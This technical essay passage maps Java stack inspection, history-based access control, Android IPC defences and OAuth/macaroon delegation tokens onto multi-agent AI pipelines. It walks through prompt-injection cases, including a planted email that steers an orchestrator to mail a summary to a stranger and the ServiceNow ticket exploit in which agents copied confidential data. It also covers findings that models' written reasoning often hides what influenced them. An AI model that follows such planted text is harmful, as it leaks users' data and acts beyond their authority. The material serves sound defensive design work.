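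Imitating the history-based method with a stack is harder. Instead of having the plug-in return a file name, the program could give it a procedure to call with the name. That procedure would try to delete the file while the plug-in's frame was still on the stack, so the check would correctly fail. But the programmer would have to restructure each exchange with untrusted code this way, which Abadi and Fournet consider impractical except for a few sensitive interfaces.

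### An approximation with a price

Information-flow control would address the problem more directly. It labels data by source or secrecy and follows the labels as the program copies and combines the data. Abadi and Fournet considered it too restrictive and impractical for general-purpose runtimes, and called their own method a "pragmatic approximation" to it. Their method tracks which code has run but not which data depends on that code, so in effect it treats everything a program does after calling B as if B had influenced it.

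That assumption is often false. Pistoia and colleagues give the example of a program that may write to any file and a helper class that has no rights. The program calls the helper to print "The program has started", then tries to open a file for writing. The helper doesn't influence the choice of file or anything else the program does. But because the helper has no rights, calling it has emptied D, so the runtime refuses to open the file.

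The program works if it opens the file first and calls the helper afterwards. An otherwise harmless change in the order of two steps can therefore break a program, and the developers may not find out until a user triggers the wrong order. They could add an Accept, but then someone has to judge whether the helper's work was harmless. Giving the helper the right to write files would also work, but a class that only prints messages would then have a right it never uses.

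The approximation can also be too lenient, because Grant and Accept restore rights regardless of the data the program will use them on. In another example from Pistoia and colleagues, a trusted library keeps the name of its log file in a public variable and enables its own privilege to open the file. An untrusted client changes the name to that of a password file and calls the library, which then overwrites the password file. The attack works both under stack inspection and when the library uses Grant. Pistoia and colleagues' own model labels the data to catch such cases.

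Threads leave a similar gap. Each thread usually has its own current rights, D, so untrusted code in one thread can write a value to shared memory without reducing the rights of another thread that reads it. Abadi and Fournet advise caution with shared memory but offer no special protection for it.

Banerjee and Naumann found that the current rights can also leak secrets. Suppose a program has the right p and calls a procedure without p only if a secret value is "yes". Afterwards, any code that can test for p can work out the secret, because p will be missing if the value was "yes". Stack inspection does not have this leak, since a caller's rights are the same before and after a call. To prevent the leak, Banerjee and Naumann analyze the program before it runs and reject such calls. The leak violates confidentiality, whereas the plug-in attacks violate integrity by letting untrusted code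 influence a trusted operation.

### History as a log of requests

The term "history-based access control" also has an older meaning. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary's *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1998) applied it to Deeds, a system that kept a selective record of a Java program's sensitive requests and used that record to determine what the program could do next.

The simplest Deeds policy lets a program read local files or open network connections, but once it has done one, it cannot do the other. As long as Deeds intercepts every request, a program from any source can do useful work with either but cannot read data from the disk and send it away. The policy needs only two yes-or-no values, which record whether the program has read a local file and whether it has opened a connection.

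A more elaborate policy classifies programs by their behavior, so nobody has to classify them in advance. A program that connects to a remote site counts as a browser and can no longer start other programs or open local files that it did not create. A program that starts another program counts as a command shell and can no longer connect to remote sites or open local files.

Deeds had to determine which program's history a request belonged to. It identified each program by a fingerprint of all its downloaded code, so that a malicious program could not pass as another by copying part of its code. It also saved histories to disk, because otherwise an attacker could have split a forbidden sequence of requests among several programs that each made only permitted ones.

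Edjlali and colleagues measured how much Deeds slowed programs down. In a test that repeatedly opened and closed files, ten policy checks on each request added less than 5 percent to the running time. The startup delay was more noticeable, between 0.4 and 5.6 seconds for seven Java applications, because Deeds had to load and fingerprint all the code before a program could start.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gave this kind of policy a general form, the security automaton. It consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them. A policy against sending messages after reading a file needs two states:

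| State | Steps allowed | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Reading a file | File read |
| No file read yet | Anything else, including sending | No file read yet |
| File read | Anything except sending | File read |

The enforcement point runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each step, it checks whether a rule permits that step in the automaton's current state, and stops the program if none does. The designer has to identify every operation that can send a message, including obscure ones, or the program can bypass the policy.

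Schneider also proved that any mechanism that only watches a program run and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties. These are policies whose violations show up after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by anything that follows. Information flow is not a safety property, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one execution. The monitor can at best enforce a stricter policy that also prevents the leak. The rule against sending after reading does this, but it also stops a program from reading a public file and then sending an unrelated message.

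An older example comes from finance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes an analyst who must not advise a company while holding inside information about its competitor. The policy groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes, and each analyst may see the data of at most one company in each class. An analyst may start with either Oil Company A or Oil Company B, but after seeing A's data may no longer see B's. Bank A's data remains available because a bank does not compete with an oil company. The system therefore has to record which companies' data each analyst has already seen.

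This record alone does not prevent indirect leaks. One analyst could copy Oil Company A's information into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works with Oil Company B could read it. Neither analyst would have directly opened the data of two competitors. Brewer and Nash therefore add a second rule that bars an analyst from writing to one company's files while able to read another company's data, unless that data is disguised so that nobody can identify the company.

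Abadi and Fournet's method can enforce a simple Chinese Wall between code from two companies. Each company's code has the right to run its own code but not its competitor's, and the policy prevents lost rights from being restored. Once company A's code has run, the program can therefore no longer run company B's. The Chinese Wall depends on this permanent loss of rights, which was a nuisance in the helper class example.

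Later work still uses the term in the older sense. *HCAP* (Tandon, Fong and Safavi-Naini, 2018) defines history-based access control as access control in which each decision depends on the history of access. It puts security automata into the digital tokens that open smart locks, so a token for someone leaving work late opens the campus gate only after it has opened the laboratory and the building.

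The two kinds of history catch different attacks. In the plug-in example, a log of sensitive requests would contain only the trusted program's deletion, because the plug-in just returned a string. Current rights would not stop a fully trusted program from reading a confidential file and then sending it over the network, because no untrusted code has run and D still contains both rights.

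## What plays the part of the stack when an agent calls tools?

An agent that hands out a task and waits for the answer is in much the same position as a procedure that has called another. The software that runs the agents could keep a stack of them and inspect it before each tool call. Most parts of the older mechanism have a counterpart:

| In Java or .NET | In an agent pipeline |
|---|---|
| Stack frame | An agent that is waiting for a sub-agent or a tool |
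| Call chain | The part of the delegation lineage whose agents are still waiting |
| Static rights | The tools and data that an agent's configuration lets it use |
| Return value | A tool's output or a sub-agent's report |
| Runtime | The program that runs the agent loop and contains the enforcement point |

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) calls the program in the last row the "harness". In its design for coding agents, the harness looks up the agent's authority in a record outside the conversation, which no text in the conversation can alter. Java's type safety similarly protected stack frames from tampering by running programs.

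The intersection rule carries over too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits each agent to the rights shared by everyone above it in the delegation chain. In its example, an agent passes a quarterly document to a specialized agent for analysis, and the specialized agent tries to write to the user's mailbox. The enforcement point blocks the write, even if an attacker fully controls the specialized agent, because nobody passed that right down.

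Static rights mean different things in the two settings, however. Java code from a stranger had few rights because the user had no reason to trust it, whereas a sub-agent often has few rights only because its task needs few.

### Returned text stays in the context

After a Java procedure returns, its caller's code is unchanged, but a sub-agent's report goes into the orchestrator's context, which the model rereads before every later tool call. Stack inspection did not cover the A-B-C pattern, in which code that has already returned influences a later operation. Agents normally work this way, because they call B to find out what to do at C.

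*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of a planted instruction matters, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In undefended runs with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 60.5 percent of the time when the instruction first appeared in round one, 15.4 percent in round two, 5.9 percent in round three and zero percent in round four. The paper attributes the difference to the model rereading the instruction at each step. An early instruction also has more remaining calls to influence, so the figures do not isolate the effect of rereading. Under either explanation, the instruction causes harm after the call that fetched it has finished.

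*Metis* (2026) describes a system that gives each child agent a filtered set of tools, so that delegating a task does not deliberately widen any agent's authority. Delegation still gives untrusted text more routes, because the text can pass from a parent's tool result into a child's prompt, or from a child's answer into something the parent later writes.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this formally, treating the conversation with the model as shared state with a label. Each new message can raise the label, and the model's answers take the label of the whole conversation. After one untrusted message, every tool call the model proposes therefore counts as untrusted. The current rights in the history-based method behave similarly, since they stay reduced until something explicitly restores them.

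The language has two ways to get back to a clean conversation. `clear` empties it. `fork` runs a subtask in a temporary copy, then discards the copy and keeps only the returned value and its label. A fork restores the caller's conversation much as stack inspection restores the caller's rights. But if the caller shows the returned value to the model, the conversation's label rises again.

### Text that chooses the next step

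In the plug-in example, the plug-in could return any string, but the program's code passed that string to `File.Delete`, so the attacker could choose only which file to delete. An orchestrator's next step is not fixed in code this way. Because a language model cannot keep instructions and data strictly apart, the text a tool returns can determine the file, the operation and the next tool. The orchestrator's own permissions may be the only firm limit on what it does next.

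*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines what this means for the harness in OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose agents can run commands and send messages on a user's behalf. An attacker who manipulates the model through its context does not have to break any policy check, because the model then issues ordinary tool calls that the harness cannot distinguish from intended ones. Only 11 of the 470 security advisories analyzed in the paper concerned the model's context, but fixing the reported faults in other parts of the software would not prevent this attack.

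An agent also can't ignore every instruction in a tool's output. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that asks the agent to confirm a request by entering a code from the user's inbox. An agent that ignored this instruction would fail at its task.

A model also cannot tell from a text alone whether the text's claim to authority is genuine. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested this with unverified entries in an agent's stored memory. In one test, all ten model services carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. But the results varied greatly with the wording. Across 50 prompts and 29 services, the average rate of attempted file deletion was between 1.2 and 20.2 percent, depending on which calls counted as attempts.

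### Asking the model why

The orchestrator's explanation for sending an email is not evidence of what caused the call, whether an enforcement point asks for the explanation or reads the reasoning that the model wrote before the call. Java's runtime had neither option. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates an explanation by the same process as its other output, without access to information about that process. Planted text can also supply a false reason along with the instruction.

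*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Those models date from early 2025, and hints in exam questions differ from planted instructions, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

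Changing the input and running the model again gives more direct evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method to study unexpected behavior in a wide range of conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. In models that reason before answering, they found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. Each investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one to two dollars, which would be expensive to repeat for every tool call.

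The harness also cannot tell when text arrives whether it will influence a later call. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that agents that reason before acting decide whether to follow a planted instruction during that reasoning, not when they read it. To give a firm guarantee, an enforcement point must therefore either assume that any text in the context may have influenced the call or keep the text away from the model that makes the call.

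### One email under four rules

Suppose a user and an orchestrator both have permission to read mail, send mail and read files, while a sub-agent has permission only to read mail. The user asks for a summary of the day's mail, which the orchestrator delegates to the sub-agent. One message, from a stranger, tells any agent that reads it to email the summary to an outside address. The sub-agent copies this instruction into its summary and finishes. The orchestrator then reads the summary and tries to email it to the stranger.

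If the enforcement point checks only the immediate caller, it allows the email, because the orchestrator may send mail. The table compares the rights that remain under the whole-stack and history rules:

| Step | Whole stack | Execution history |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator starts | {read mail, send mail, read files} | {read mail, send mail, read files} |
| The sub-agent reads the mail | {read mail} | {read mail} |
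| The sub-agent returns its summary | {read mail, send mail, read files} | {read mail} |
| The orchestrator tries to send | **Allow** | **Refuse** |

Data tracking would label the stranger's message as untrusted. The label would follow the text into the summary and stay with the address that the orchestrator took from it. If the policy barred untrusted text from choosing a recipient, the enforcement point would refuse the email.

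Now suppose the mail contains no planted instruction, and the user asks the orchestrator to summarize it and send the summary to a colleague, Priya. The same agents run in the same order:

| Rule | What it checks | Stranger planted the request | User made the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate caller | The orchestrator's permissions | Allow | Allow |
| Whole stack | The user's and the orchestrator's permissions | Allow | Allow |
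| Execution history | The permissions of the user, the orchestrator and the sub-agent | Refuse | Refuse |
| Data tracking | Where the recipient's address came from | Refuse | Allow, if the system can show that the address came from the user |

The history rule blocks legitimate work here, and data tracking may too. The two rules that allow Priya's email also allow the stranger's. The first three rules can't distinguish the two emails because they depend only on who took part and with what permissions, which are the same in both cases. The emails differ in what the user asked for and where the address came from.

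The history rule's refusal of the stranger's email has little to do with the stranger. The orchestrator lost the right to send mail because it ran a sub-agent that lacked that right, and the sub-agent lacked it because summarizing does not require it. If an administrator gave the sub-agent that right, the pipeline would be less safe, but the rule would allow both emails. The rule would also allow both if the orchestrator read the mail itself, because no less privileged agent would have run.

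A closer equivalent of the history-based method would treat the author of a message like code that has run. The rule from Willison and Bista's exchange does this by lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text. Surapani and colleagues propose a milder version, in which an agent that has read untrusted content needs fresh authorization before writing anything in the same session. Either rule would catch the stranger's email no matter which agent read the mail. Either would also stop the email to Priya if the day's mail included any message from an outsider, although someone could approve it under the milder version.

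Data tracking lets Priya's email through only if the system sets her address before the summary enters the orchestrator's context. If the orchestrator fills in the address after reading the summary, the labeling rules of Garby and colleagues treat the whole tool call as untrusted, because the summary could have influenced the choice of address, even if it did not. Setting the address first is impossible if the user asks to send the summary to whoever wrote about the budget, because the address then has to come from the mail.

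Requests of that sort cause trouble for existing defenses. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that estimate how strongly outside text influenced a tool call. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, and the agent has to look up her account number. The paper compared 24 pairs of cases in which the authorized action stayed the same and only the source of one needed value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. Taking the value from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, under both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than making the action unauthorized did. With the threshold set to flag no authorized actions, the guardrails caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with the other.

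The guardrails were measuring influence, which is different from permission. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for records of what agents do, where a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

A check could instead compare the tool call with the user's request. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes an agent that reads a PDF with planted instructions, changes a customer's email address and triggers a password reset. Every credential is valid and the delegation chain is intact, but the user asked only for a summary. Kale proposes that the software around the model sign a record of the request and the operation it requires, and that tools refuse any other operation. This would stop the stranger's email and allow Priya's. If the record named only the operation,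 however, a planted instruction could still redirect an email the user had requested. Something would also have to translate the user's plain-language request into a list of operations before the model read any outside text.

### A support ticket in ServiceNow

A documented case shows how someone who plants a text can escape the lineage. Companies use ServiceNow's software for support tickets and other work, and its Now Assist agents can recruit each other for tasks one cannot do alone. In November 2025, The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* reported that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had found that an attacker could exploit this.

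In his test, Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. This user filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. An administrator then used an agent that reads and categorizes tickets. The planted text led it to enlist a second agent that could edit records, and the contents of a confidential ticket ended up in the low-privileged user's ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an attacker's account an administrator and to email data out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. These were demonstrations by AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, on a system Costello had set up. The company reports no real attack.

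According to AppOmni, Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of the user who wrote the planted text. The agents therefore acted with an administrator's rights. A delegation lineage would have run from the administrator to the agents and left out the user who planted the text, because that user had not delegated anything to an agent. A check on that user's rights would have stopped the copying, because the user had no access to the confidential ticket.

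Whether a whole-stack rule would have helped depends on how Now Assist passes work between agents. The categorizing agent's job did not include editing records. If the rule treated each agent's own tools as its permissions, and the categorizing agent was still waiting while the second agent worked, the enforcement point would have refused the edit. But Now Assist hands out tasks through a central engine, so the categorizing agent may already have reported back when the engine called the second agent. In that case, it would no longer have been on the stack, and the edit would have gone through. A history rule would have refused the edit in either case, but it would also have refused one from an administrator who really wanted a ticket categorized and then updated.

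ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. His main recommendations limit what the agents can do, whoever is behind the request. He advises administrators to put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that only reads tickets cannot recruit one that edits them, and to require a user's approval before powerful tools run.

### When only checked values come back

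An agent pipeline resembles a stack more closely if sub-agents cannot return free text. In Wen and colleagues' system, before the main agent calls a tool, it declares which fields it wants, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's raw output in a separate context, returns only the completed fields to the main agent, and then disappears.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, 30.7 percent of attacks succeeded without any defense. Separate contexts alone reduced that to 2.2 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 63.5 to 56.1 percent. The full system also checks the workers' riskier tool calls. If a call fails the check, the system removes text that looks like instructions and tries again. With these checks added, 0.8 percent of attacks succeeded and task completion rose to 64.4 percent. The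 same checks without separate contexts let 8.6 percent of attacks through, so keeping raw output away from the main agent made a large difference.

In the mail example, suppose the sub-agent could return only the number of urgent messages. The stranger might make it return the wrong number, but couldn't use that number to instruct the orchestrator to send an email. Like the untrusted plug-in, the stranger could corrupt a value but not choose what happens to it. Restoring the orchestrator's full rights when the sub-agent returns, as stack inspection does, would then be much less risky. Some risk would remain, since the plug-in needed only a well-formed file name to get the password file deleted.

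Text fields weaken this protection. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such fields can still carry an attacker's words, and the main agent's final check tests only whether the returned value is valid JSON, a common format for structured data. A mail summary is mostly text, yet the orchestrator could still send one to Priya safely if the harness attached it without showing it to the model. But if the user asked the orchestrator to do whatever Priya's latest message requests, it would have to read and follow that message.

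## Can a record of the chain be trusted between separate programs?

A Java program could not alter its own call stack, because the runtime that performed the check also kept the record. Two agents on different companies' servers share no such runtime. When one sends the other a request, the receiver learns who else is behind it only from what the sender passes on, and the sender may be malicious or may have been tricked. Wallach and Felten considered this problem in 1998 for Java programs that call procedures on other machines.

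### Statements from another machine

In their design, the two machines first set up an encrypted channel, over which each proves that it holds a particular private key. The calling machine then sends its current frame's statements along with the call. Suppose `CleanUp`, the library procedure from the earlier example, is running on machine 1, has enabled the right to delete files, and asks machine 2 to delete one. Machine 2 cannot tell whether `CleanUp` authorized this, so it adds the sender's name to the statement, making it "machine 1 says `CleanUp` says Ok(delete)". The ordinary check then requires every speaker in the chain to have the right, so the deletion goes ahead only if machine 2's policy trusts both `CleanUp` and machine 1 to delete the file.

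Stack frames have no meaning outside their own machine, so the sender replaces each frame's name with the key that signed its code. Unsigned code has no rights in this model, and the sender can leave out that code's statements.

Suppose machine 1 is malicious. It can invent callers, but each one must also have the right to delete. Its best option is to send a plain Ok(delete), which arrives as "machine 1 says Ok(delete)". Machine 1 could have made that statement honestly, since any principal may authorize an operation in its own name. It could also leave out an applet that started the request, but that has the same effect as enabling its own privilege. In each case, lying gets it no rights beyond those the second machine already gives it.

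A malicious program on an honest machine gains nothing either. The machine reports the program's statements accurately, so the check gives the same answer as if the program were running on the second machine.

Wallach and Felten left building the system to future work. Their argument about lying relies on the fact that, in stack inspection, adding a caller to the chain can only remove rights. In many agent systems, adding a caller can also add rights. For example, a company might let an assistant read the salary file only when it is working for the payroll manager. The assistant could then gain access by falsely naming the manager, so someone else has to vouch for the name.

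### Two systems for Android phones

In 2011, two groups of researchers built versions of stack inspection that worked across separate programs on an Android phone. Android runs each app in its own process, with its own permissions, and apps can send each other messages. An app that acts on other apps' messages can therefore become a confused deputy.

In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 (37 percent) were at risk because they held permissions and had a component that any other app could contact. They also found 15 flaws in 5 of the 16 apps that came with the phone, and built a working attack for each. For example, the Settings app accepted the same messages from any app that it accepted from its own buttons, so an app with no permissions could switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off.

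Their defense, IPC Inspection, has the operating system reduce an app's permissions when it receives a message. (IPC stands for inter-process communication.) If a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, then

new rights of D = rights of D ∩ rights of R

The requester's rights stay the same. If D then sends a message to a third app, that app keeps only the rights that all three share. It can't regain the lost rights while that copy of the app is running.

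Felt and colleagues explain why they did not use either of the older methods unchanged. Ordinary stack inspection would miss the requester, because an Android app often handles a request by sending messages to itself, and each message starts a new stack on which the requester does not appear. Under the history-based method, an app would lose rights whenever a less privileged app replied to it. Abadi and Fournet had let programmers restore such rights, but Felt and colleagues expected some developers to do so automatically whenever a permission check failed.

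Felt and colleagues therefore decided that replies would not reduce any app's rights. This leaves the A-B-C problem unsolved, because an unprivileged app can still send back a malicious value that a privileged app then acts on. They acknowledge the gap and accept it because they consider such attacks uncommon. That would be a poor assumption for agents, which call each other mainly to use the reply.

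A permanent loss of rights would also be a nuisance to someone using the app, so the modified Android starts a separate copy to handle a message from a less privileged sender. An app that cannot run in several copies keeps losing rights until it exits, but it can refuse messages from senders that lack the permissions it needs.

The prototype blocked all the attacks the researchers built. Its main drawback is that requesting apps need every permission their deputies use, including permissions the apps never use themselves. Felt and colleagues suggest asking the phone's owner to approve such requests one at a time, but they did not build this.

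The other system, *Quire* (Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues), attaches the record to the request without changing the app's own permissions. Each message between apps includes the list of apps that led to it. Suppose a malicious app with no right to the phone's location requests it through a trusted map app, which calls the location service. The service receives a list with both apps on it and refuses the request because the malicious app lacks the right. To use its own right regardless of who called it, the map app can drop its callers from the list, much as Java code enables a privilege.

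This arrangement avoids some of the awkwardness of IPC Inspection. One copy of an app can serve several requesters, since each request has its own list. An app that postpones a request can save the list with it.

The list of callers has no signature. The operating system supplies the immediate caller's identity, which no app can forge, but the earlier names are ordinary text that an app could change. Dietz and colleagues accept this for the same reason as Wallach and Felten, who also relied on the fact that extra names can only reduce rights. (Wallach worked on both designs.)

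Quire has a separate mechanism for cases where a false statement could help the sender. An app signs data using a secret key that it shares with the operating system. For example, a game can sign a purchase order and pass it to a payment app, which cannot change the price without invalidating the signature. On a 2010 phone, signing took about 20 microseconds plus 15 for each kilobyte of data. Verifying took 556 microseconds plus 96 per kilobyte, mainly because the app had to call another process to do it.

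Because a payment company's server cannot ask the phone's operating system to verify a signature, the operating system verifies it and then sends the request over a connection that it authenticates with a key no app can read. The server receives the purchase order and the list of apps, and must trust the phone for both. An owner who removes the phone's built-in restrictions could send any list, so Dietz and colleagues recommend that servers treat the information as a useful signal and keep their other defenses against fraud.

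### The programs that launched a process

A Linux security system called TOMOYO bases permissions on a different chain, the sequence of programs that led to the one now running. Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *TOMOYO Linux*, a translation of their 2012 Japanese paper, give the example of a shell, the program that accepts typed commands. The same shell can start in different ways:

| How the user logged in | Programs that led to the shell |
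|---|---|
| At the machine itself | `init`, then `agetty`, then `login`, then the shell `bash` |
| Over the network | `init`, then a startup script, then the remote-login server `sshd` (twice), then the shell `bash` |

An administrator can let the shell in the top row run any program and restrict the one below it to a few. Ordinary Linux cannot make this distinction reliably, because it discards its information about a process when the process ends. TOMOYO keeps the whole sequence of programs, including those that have finished.

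The administrator writes the permissions for each sequence of programs, and TOMOYO does not compute them as an intersection. A longer sequence can therefore have more rights than a shorter one, so a process might gain by misreporting its origins. It cannot do so, because the kernel keeps the record. But the record covers only which programs launched which, so a shell that has read a malicious file has the same sequence as one that has not.

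All the working systems described so far depend on a single operating system that monitors each message or launch. Agents that run on different companies' machines have no such shared system, so their developers usually put the record of the chain in a token.

### What a delegation token records

Most current designs build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another service without sharing a password. An authorization server issues an access token to the application, which presents it to the service.

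*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, covers services that call other services. A service sends the token it received to an authorization server and gets back a new one for the next call. The new token may make the service indistinguishable from the user, which the standard calls impersonation, or identify both the user and the service acting for the user, which it calls delegation.

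For delegation, the token has a field named `act`, short for "actor". If an orchestrator passes a task to a mail agent, the mail agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "scope": "read_mail",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The `aud` field identifies the service the token is for, the first `sub` identifies the user, and `scope` lists the rights. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the mail agent, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the orchestrator. Each further handoff adds a level of nesting, with the earliest actor always innermost.

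This looks like a portable call stack, but the standard forbids services from using it as one. Section 4.1 requires the service that receives a token to base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". A mail service would violate the standard if it refused a request because an earlier actor, such as the orchestrator, lacked a right.

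The rule applies to the service that receives the token. The authorization server can still examine the earlier actors when it decides what to put in a new token, and if it does, the service can reasonably ignore them afterwards. But the standard does not require the server to examine them. It also allows, but does not require, the new token to have fewer rights than the old one.

Two proposals address gaps in the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a delegation path over successive exchanges. It defines six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the path a token discloses and in whether the path is only declared or also verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that different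 types of OAuth token also lack a consistent way to represent the actors. Both are drafts, so a service cannot yet count on receiving a path in either form.

### Tokens that can only narrow

Another family of tokens enforces attenuation. The best-known example is the macaroon, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. The issuer creates a token and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, such as "read only" or "expires at noon", and compute a new signature from the old one:

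new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key with a message and is impractical to reverse. The holder passes on the restrictions and the new signature but keeps the old signature private. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way. To remove a restriction it received, the recipient would need the earlier signature, which it cannot work out from the new one. The issuer can detect any tampering by repeating the computation from its secret key.

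Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures for the same purpose. Any service with the issuer's public key can verify a Biscuit token, whereas verifying a macaroon requires the secret key.

A macaroon guarantees that nobody has removed a restriction, but unlike a nested `act` field, it need not identify who handled the token.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that narrows agents' tokens and records who passed them on. Its policy engine issues a signed token for each tool call it approves. The token specifies the agent, action, resource, session, expiry time and budget (the number of calls allowed). In the paper's example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

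An agent can pass part of this authority to another agent in the same session. The new token must have the same action and resource as the old one, no larger budget and no later expiry. It must allow fewer handoffs than the old one, so every chain eventually ends. Because the resource cannot change, an agent with a token for a whole mailbox cannot pass on access to just one day's mail. The policy engine would have to issue a separate token for that.

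Before a tool runs, a gateway verifies the chain from the newest token back to the original. At each handoff, it checks that the delegating agent's signature is valid, that the new token is no broader than its parent, and that nobody has revoked the new token. It then verifies the policy engine's signature on the original token. The gateway repeats these checks for every call and never reuses an earlier result.

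The revocation check matters because AgentCap can withdraw an agent's tokens in the middle of a session. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, which falls by 30 percent after every refused request or suspicious outcome. After two, the score is 0.39 and the agent can no longer write. After three, it is 0.27 and the agent loses all its tokens. If a supervisor loses a token it has passed to a worker, the worker's next call also fails, even though the worker itself has not changed.

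In Suresh and Gao's tests with GPT-5.4, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Those benchmarks mostly test a single agent's tool calls, so they provide little evidence about chains. The controlled scenarios with several agents are more relevant, and in those AgentCap blocked every unauthorized call and allowed every legitimate one. Suresh and Gao designed these scenarios to exercise the rules, so the results show that the rules work as intended, but not how well a company's policy would fit real work.

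### Three handoffs

If every handoff can only narrow a token, a service may not need to examine the whole chain. Suppose a user may read mail, send mail and read files. The user gives a task to an orchestrator, which passes part of it to a mail assistant, which in turn asks a summarizer for help. Each new token contains the rights in the previous token that the receiving agent's own configuration also permits:

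| Handoff | Permitted by the recipient's configuration | Token |
|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | {read mail, send mail, read files, edit calendar} | {read mail, send mail, read files} |
| Orchestrator to mail assistant | {read mail, send mail, edit calendar} | {read mail, send mail} |
| Mail assistant to summarizer | {read mail, read files} | {read mail} |

A whole-stack rule would intersect the user's rights with those of all three agents. The only right they all share is "read mail", which is also the only right in the last token.

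This is true of any chain that narrows at every step. Call the tokens T₁, T₂ and T₃. If T₁ contains everything in T₂, and T₂ contains everything in T₃, then

T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ T₃ = T₃

The mail service can therefore check only the last token and get the same answer as checking all of them. For much the same reason, security-passing style replaced the search of Java's stack with a single set of current rights.

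The service still needs proof that each step narrowed the permissions. A macaroon's signature provides it, because a holder can only add restrictions. An ordinary signed token from an authorization server does not, unless the service can rely on the server never to exchange a token for a broader one.

Budgets need more care than sets of rights. A supervisor allowed three calls could give two workers three calls each, and both tokens would satisfy the rule that a child's budget cannot exceed its parent's. To keep the total at three, the gateway would also have to count the workers' calls against the supervisor's budget.

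### When the last token is out of date

The equation compares the tokens as they were at the time of each handoff. Later events can make the last token wrong, and a token that did not come from narrowing the previous one may have been too broad from the start. The table shows what would happen in the example:

| Event | Rights in the last token | Rights after checking every handoff |
|---|---|---|
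| Nothing changes | {read mail} | {read mail} |
| The user revokes the orchestrator's right to read mail | {read mail} | None |
| A server issues the summarizer a new token based only on its configuration | {read mail, read files} | {read mail} |
| An attacker takes over the orchestrator | {read mail} | {read mail} |

Revocation is a problem because a token is a copy. Unlike a stack frame, it still exists after the agent that passed it on has finished or lost its rights. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Whether revoking the old token also cancels the new one depends on the system.

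To detect a revocation, the service has to consult an up-to-date list of revoked tokens, as AgentCap's gateway does. Checking every signature in the chain is not enough, because the signatures all remain valid after a revocation. When the service cannot consult the list, a short token lifetime limits the damage.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes relying less on tokens. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents cannot change after a server issues it, and that agents which delegate repeatedly would need many nested tokens. They suggest instead a central graph of who has delegated what to whom, which the service checks at each request. Removing a connection from the graph takes effect at the next check. The graph can also include conditions, such as letting an agent read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network. But every participating service must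 be able to reach the graph and must trust whoever maintains it, which is easier to arrange within one company than between several.

The summarizer's new token, in the third row, is a problem because the server did not derive it from the mail assistant's token. The server included the right to read files because the summarizer's configuration permits it, although the mail assistant had no such right to pass on. A service that checked only the last token would let the summarizer read files, whereas one that checked every handoff would refuse, if it could still obtain the earlier tokens. Under the OAuth standard, the service would see the earlier actors' names but not their rights, and it could not use the names in its decision.

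### An agent compromised after the handoff

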